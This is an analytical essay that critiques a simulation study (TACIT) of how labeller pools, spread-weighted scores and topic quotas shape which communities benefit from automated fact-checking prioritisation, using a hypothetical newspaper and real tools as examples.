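The majority gained more than the minority under every option. The knowledgeable pool, here the experts, helped both communities most. Checking the top claims in each topic was the only change that increased the minority's gain and reduced the majority's.

Drawing training claims equally from each community was meant to stop the model from overlooking the minority, but it helped the majority far more. This may be because the sample includes more claims that circulate among the experts. These are more often true, so the training data has a clearer contrast between true and false claims. A model that is better at finding falsehoods in general will still rank those that spread most widely first, and most of those probably circulate among the majority.

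Neumann and Wolczynski present their figures as a guide to the order of the effects, not as estimates for any real network. The ten repetitions show how much results vary between samples of accounts, but all ten use the same assumptions about how people behave.

### Whether the stratified pool is less fair

Whether a stratified pool is fairer than a representative one depends on the measure. It is less fair by the ratio, but it gives the minority 70 per cent more benefit.

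| Measure | Representative | Stratified | Knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority's benefit | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.032 |
| Majority's benefit minus minority's | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| Majority's benefit divided by minority's | 1.70 | 1.82 | 1.50 |

The knowledgeable pool does best on the first and last measures and worst on the middle one. For most purposes, the minority's own benefit seems to matter most. An immigrant worker who might be misled about a work permit is better off with the stratified pool, even if citizens gain more from it. The gap between the groups matters more when they compete, as they do in an election, because the less informed group may lose influence.

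None of these measures shows how misinformed each community remained. If the majority saw more falsehoods to begin with, it had more to gain from their removal, which could partly explain a ratio above 1.

The difference between 1.70 and 1.82 is also too small to rely on. Each of the seven ratios equals one rounded effect divided by another, which suggests that the researchers calculated the ratios after rounding. An effect printed as 0.010 could be anything from 0.0095 to 0.0105. Because of rounding alone, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.57 to 1.84 for the representative pool and from 1.74 to 1.91 for the stratified pool. These ranges overlap, even before allowing for standard errors of 0.001 to 0.002 on each effect. The larger differences, between 1.33 and 1.86 for training claims and between 1.94 and 1.32 for the use of scores, are too big for rounding to explain.

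### A labelling rule that contradicts the results

The paper's Equation 5 gives the probability that a labeller with belief B marks a claim as check-worthy:

- B if the claim is false;
- 1 − B if the claim is true;
- 0.05 if it is neither.

The results show that the experts' labels reduced misinformation the most, which conflicts with how B is defined. A low B means good knowledge, so an expert with a B of 0.1 would mark only 10 per cent of false claims as check-worthy, but 90 per cent of true ones. A model trained on the experts' labels should therefore send fact-checkers mainly claims that are true, which they would leave in circulation.

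To see how the rule would rank the pools, suppose the experts make up 5 per cent of the network and have a belief of 0.1, while everybody else has a belief of 0.7.

| Pool | Average belief | False claims marked | True claims marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 0.67 | 67% | 33% |
| Stratified | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| Knowledgeable | 0.10 | 10% | 90% |

Under the printed rule, the representative pool is best at picking out false claims and the knowledgeable pool is worst, the opposite of the order Neumann and Wolczynski report. Changing the assumed beliefs doesn't remove this mismatch, because a pool with a lower average belief always marks fewer false claims.

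The simplest explanation is that the simulation used the reverse of the printed rule. That would swap the last two columns and put the knowledgeable pool first, as in the results. The representative pool would then mark more true claims than false ones, but it could still produce some benefit, because false claims spread further and the final score rises with spread. The paper's text counts against this explanation because it describes the rule the same way as the equation, so any error is more than a misplaced symbol.

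The contradiction remains unresolved. Neumann's list of publications includes the paper without noting a correction. The description of the public code repository, *TACIT*, explains which files run the simulation and build the training data, but not how a labeller decides. Reading those files should show which rule the simulation used. Until somebody checks, the simulation's ranking of the pools is poor evidence that knowledgeable people make the best labellers.

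#### Labellers with no stake in the answer

Even if the reversed rule is right, we can learn little from the simulation about giving a minority more influence. The labelling rule depends on what people know but not on how much the topic matters to them. A simulated immigrant is no more likely to mark a claim about immigrants' work permits for checking than an equally false claim about citizens' unions.

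The majority and the minority also start with the same beliefs, so at first they give the same labels on average. Their beliefs can diverge later because people respond more strongly to topics that matter to them, but the set-up includes nothing like the passport claim, on which immigrants and other residents disagree sharply. Replacing majority labellers with minority ones therefore changes very little.

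The stratified pool differs from the representative one mainly in having more experts. With three communities, experts supply a third of the labels in the stratified pool and a much smaller share in the representative pool. The benefit rises with the experts' share, so it is smallest with the representative pool, larger with the stratified pool and largest with the knowledgeable pool. The comparison is therefore closer to a test of the effect of expertise than of giving communities equal rather than proportional say.

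### Scores based on spread

The simulated classifier's inputs describe how many followers the posters and readers have, how central they are in the network, how many accounts each post has reached and how many reposts separate it from the original. They don't include a claim's words or topic, so the classifier can learn that labellers favour a topic only if claims on that topic spread in a distinctive way.

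This limits what any change of labellers could achieve, because a classifier can't learn from information missing from its data. A classifier that reads the words could distinguish a claim about work permits from one about unions, so the choice of labellers might matter more than it did in TACIT. It would also make mistakes about topics, whereas the simulated fact-checkers who choose the top claims in each topic always know each claim's topic. Neumann and Wolczynski acknowledge that sorting real claims by topic would add errors and another possible source of bias.

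Predicted spread also affects the final score directly, because it is multiplied by the share of labellers who want the claim checked. Suppose the passport claim is predicted to reach 800 people, and a claim about parking charges 3,000. If 40 per cent of labellers want the parking claim checked, its score is 0.4 × 3,000 = 1,200. The passport claim could score at most 800, even if every labeller said yes, so no choice of labellers could put it first.

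Multiplying by spread makes sense if harm grows in proportion to the number of readers, but it works poorly for claims that endanger a small group or that can cause harm if just one violent person believes them. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues warn that the link between a claim's spread and its potential effects is limited. People in the UK saw the content in their study tens of millions of times, although most of the items had little or no potential to cause specific harm.

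The simulation multiplied the scores by predicted spread in all 12 combinations, so its results can't show how much of the majority's advantage comes from this step. Rerunning it without the multiplication would be a useful test.

### How the selection rule can cancel the choice of labellers

The same thing can happen at the newspaper. Suppose it has time to check two of four claims, of which three concern local services and the fourth is the passport claim. Suppose also that immigrants are 10 per cent of residents and that the model predicts both support and readership perfectly.

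| Claim | Other residents who want a check | Immigrants who want a check | Readers | Score, representative pool | Score, stratified pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School places | 60% | 60% | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Parking charges | 50% | 30% | 3,000 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Swimming pool | 40% | 40% | 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Passport | 20% | 80% | 800 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

The next table shows which claims the newspaper would check under different rules. Rules with a cut-off can select more or fewer than two claims.

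| Selection rule | Representative pool | Stratified pool |
|---|---|---|
| Two highest scores | school, parking | school, passport |
| Two highest scores after multiplying by readers | school, parking | school, parking |
| Highest score in each topic | school, passport | school, passport |
| Every score above 0.55 | school | school |
| Every score above 0.45 | school, parking | school, passport |
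| Every score above 0.25 | all four | all four |

The newspaper could pay for a stratified pool of labellers and then cancel its effect by multiplying the scores by readership. It could also keep the cheaper representative pool and still get the passport claim checked by reserving a place for each topic among the claims it checks. If it uses a cut-off score instead, the choice of pool affects whether a claim is checked only if the cut-off falls between the scores the two pools would give that claim.

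#### What a topic quota costs

In TACIT, a quota that reserved equal numbers of checks for each topic improved the minority's result by 0.004 and worsened the majority's by 0.006. Out of every 100 accounts, 75 in the majority would lose 0.006 each, or 0.45 in total, while fewer than 25 in the minority would gain 0.004 each, or less than 0.10 in total. If gains and losses counted equally for both groups, the quota would do more harm than good.

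Neumann and Wolczynski argue that it can still be right to divert checks to a minority that is particularly at risk or ill informed. On their figures, each unit of benefit to the minority would have to be worth at least four and a half times as much as a unit of benefit to the majority. That ratio could be reasonable if the majority understands union rules slightly less well and the minority avoids deportation. But the simulation measures both outcomes only as changes in belief, so it can't show whether the minority's benefit is worth that much more.

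A smaller quota, such as one check in ten to match immigrants' share of the town, might be easier to defend. With only two topics, equal treatment in TACIT gave the minority's topic half of all checks, although the minority had less than a quarter of the accounts. The newspaper could also set a minimum score, so that it doesn't have to check a trivial claim on a quiet day just to fill the quota.

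Whoever defines the topics has the same power as someone who divides labellers into groups. If the newspaper splits local services into schools, roads and leisure, and gives each of these the same number of checks as immigration, immigration's share falls from a half to a quarter. Topics also correspond only roughly to communities. Immigrants have children at the town's schools, and a rumour that immigrants get free housing may interest other residents more than it interests immigrants.

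The choice of labellers still determines which claims rank highest within a topic. If the newspaper checks only one immigration claim each week, a representative pool might rank the housing rumour above the passport claim every time. The newspaper could avoid this by using immigrants' labels to choose the immigration claim and the representative pool's labels to choose the rest.

In TACIT, replacing the representative pool with the knowledgeable one improved the minority's result by 0.022, more than five times as much as the topic quota did. If that figure still holds after a check of the labelling rule, the newspaper should not treat quotas as a substitute for good labels.

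### What real fact-checking tools show

Fact-checkers have used automated scores for years, but no field study seems to have measured which communities benefit. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) reports that fact-checkers in the Duke Reporters' Lab project used ClaimBuster's scores. It also describes how fact-checkers can give feedback on whether a system's scores reflect a claim's real check-worthiness, which its builders can use to tune the system. Fact-checkers who give this feedback gradually become labellers. A newspaper that trained its model on residents' answers and then tuned it on its editors' reactions could end up with a model of the editors' priorities.

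Full Fact's system comes closest to selection by topic. According to *How Full Fact Scales Human Fact-Checking With AI*, a News Machines newsletter article, Full Fact's journalists receive ranked lists of the day's top claims each morning, organised by topic. The lists helped them find a misreported study of prostate cancer. Full Fact contacted the study's author, who corrected the report and alerted the newspaper. The newspaper then published a correction. The check was useful, but it doesn't show what the journalists would have found with a single list, or whether organising claims by topic helps smaller communities.

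*Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* cites fact-checkers' complaints about Meta's monitoring tool, which ranked claims using signals such as users' flags and measures of popularity. The fact-checkers didn't know how Meta combined these signals and found the ranking hard to trust. They also couldn't tell whether popularity was pushing a small community's claims down the list.

The study tested a more open design with 16 professional fact-checkers. Its prototype gave each claim separate scores for whether it was verifiable, likely to be false, likely to be harmful and of interest to the public. Users could adjust each score's weight with a slider and watch the ranking change, or describe a new filter in ordinary language for a language model to apply.

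Suppose one claim scores 0.9 for harm and 0.2 for public interest, while another scores 0.3 and 0.8. With equal weights, both average 0.55. If a fact-checker gives harm 70 per cent of the weight, the first claim rises to 0.69 and the second falls to 0.45. Two fact-checkers using the same model and labels could therefore choose different claims. The researchers found that participants implicitly ranked the criteria, and a fixed formula might not match that ranking. Their study examined how fact-checkers choose claims, not what happened to people exposed to those claims.

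Newsroom fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have also tried selecting claims by harm since 2024, using the model described in *Fact checking what matters*. Researchers could use those trials to compare the benefits to different communities, if the organisations recorded which claims they would have checked without the model.

Real checks are also less effective than simulated ones. In TACIT, a false claim disappears from the whole network as soon as fact-checkers reject it. A real check takes time, copies of the claim may survive, and the people who believed it may never see the correction. If the newspaper checks the passport claim but publishes the result only in English, immigrants who read little English may gain nothing from it.

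### Measuring who gets the checks

The newspaper can measure part of this with labels it already has. For each group, it can add up the shares of people who wanted each chosen claim checked. The sum is the average number of chosen checks that a person in that group wanted. In the example, checking the school and parking claims gives immigrants an average of 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 and other residents 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Replacing the parking claim with the passport claim raises the average for immigrants to 1.4, but lowers it to 0.8 for other residents and from 1.08 to 0.86 for the whole town.

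This counts people's wishes rather than the effect on what they believe. To measure that effect, the newspaper could choose at random each week whether to check the claims with the highest scores overall or those with the highest scores in each topic. At the end of the week, it could ask new samples of immigrants and other residents whether they believed the false claims that had circulated, including those it hadn't checked. It would need many weeks of data, because the number of false claims varies, and enough immigrants in each sample to detect a modest difference.
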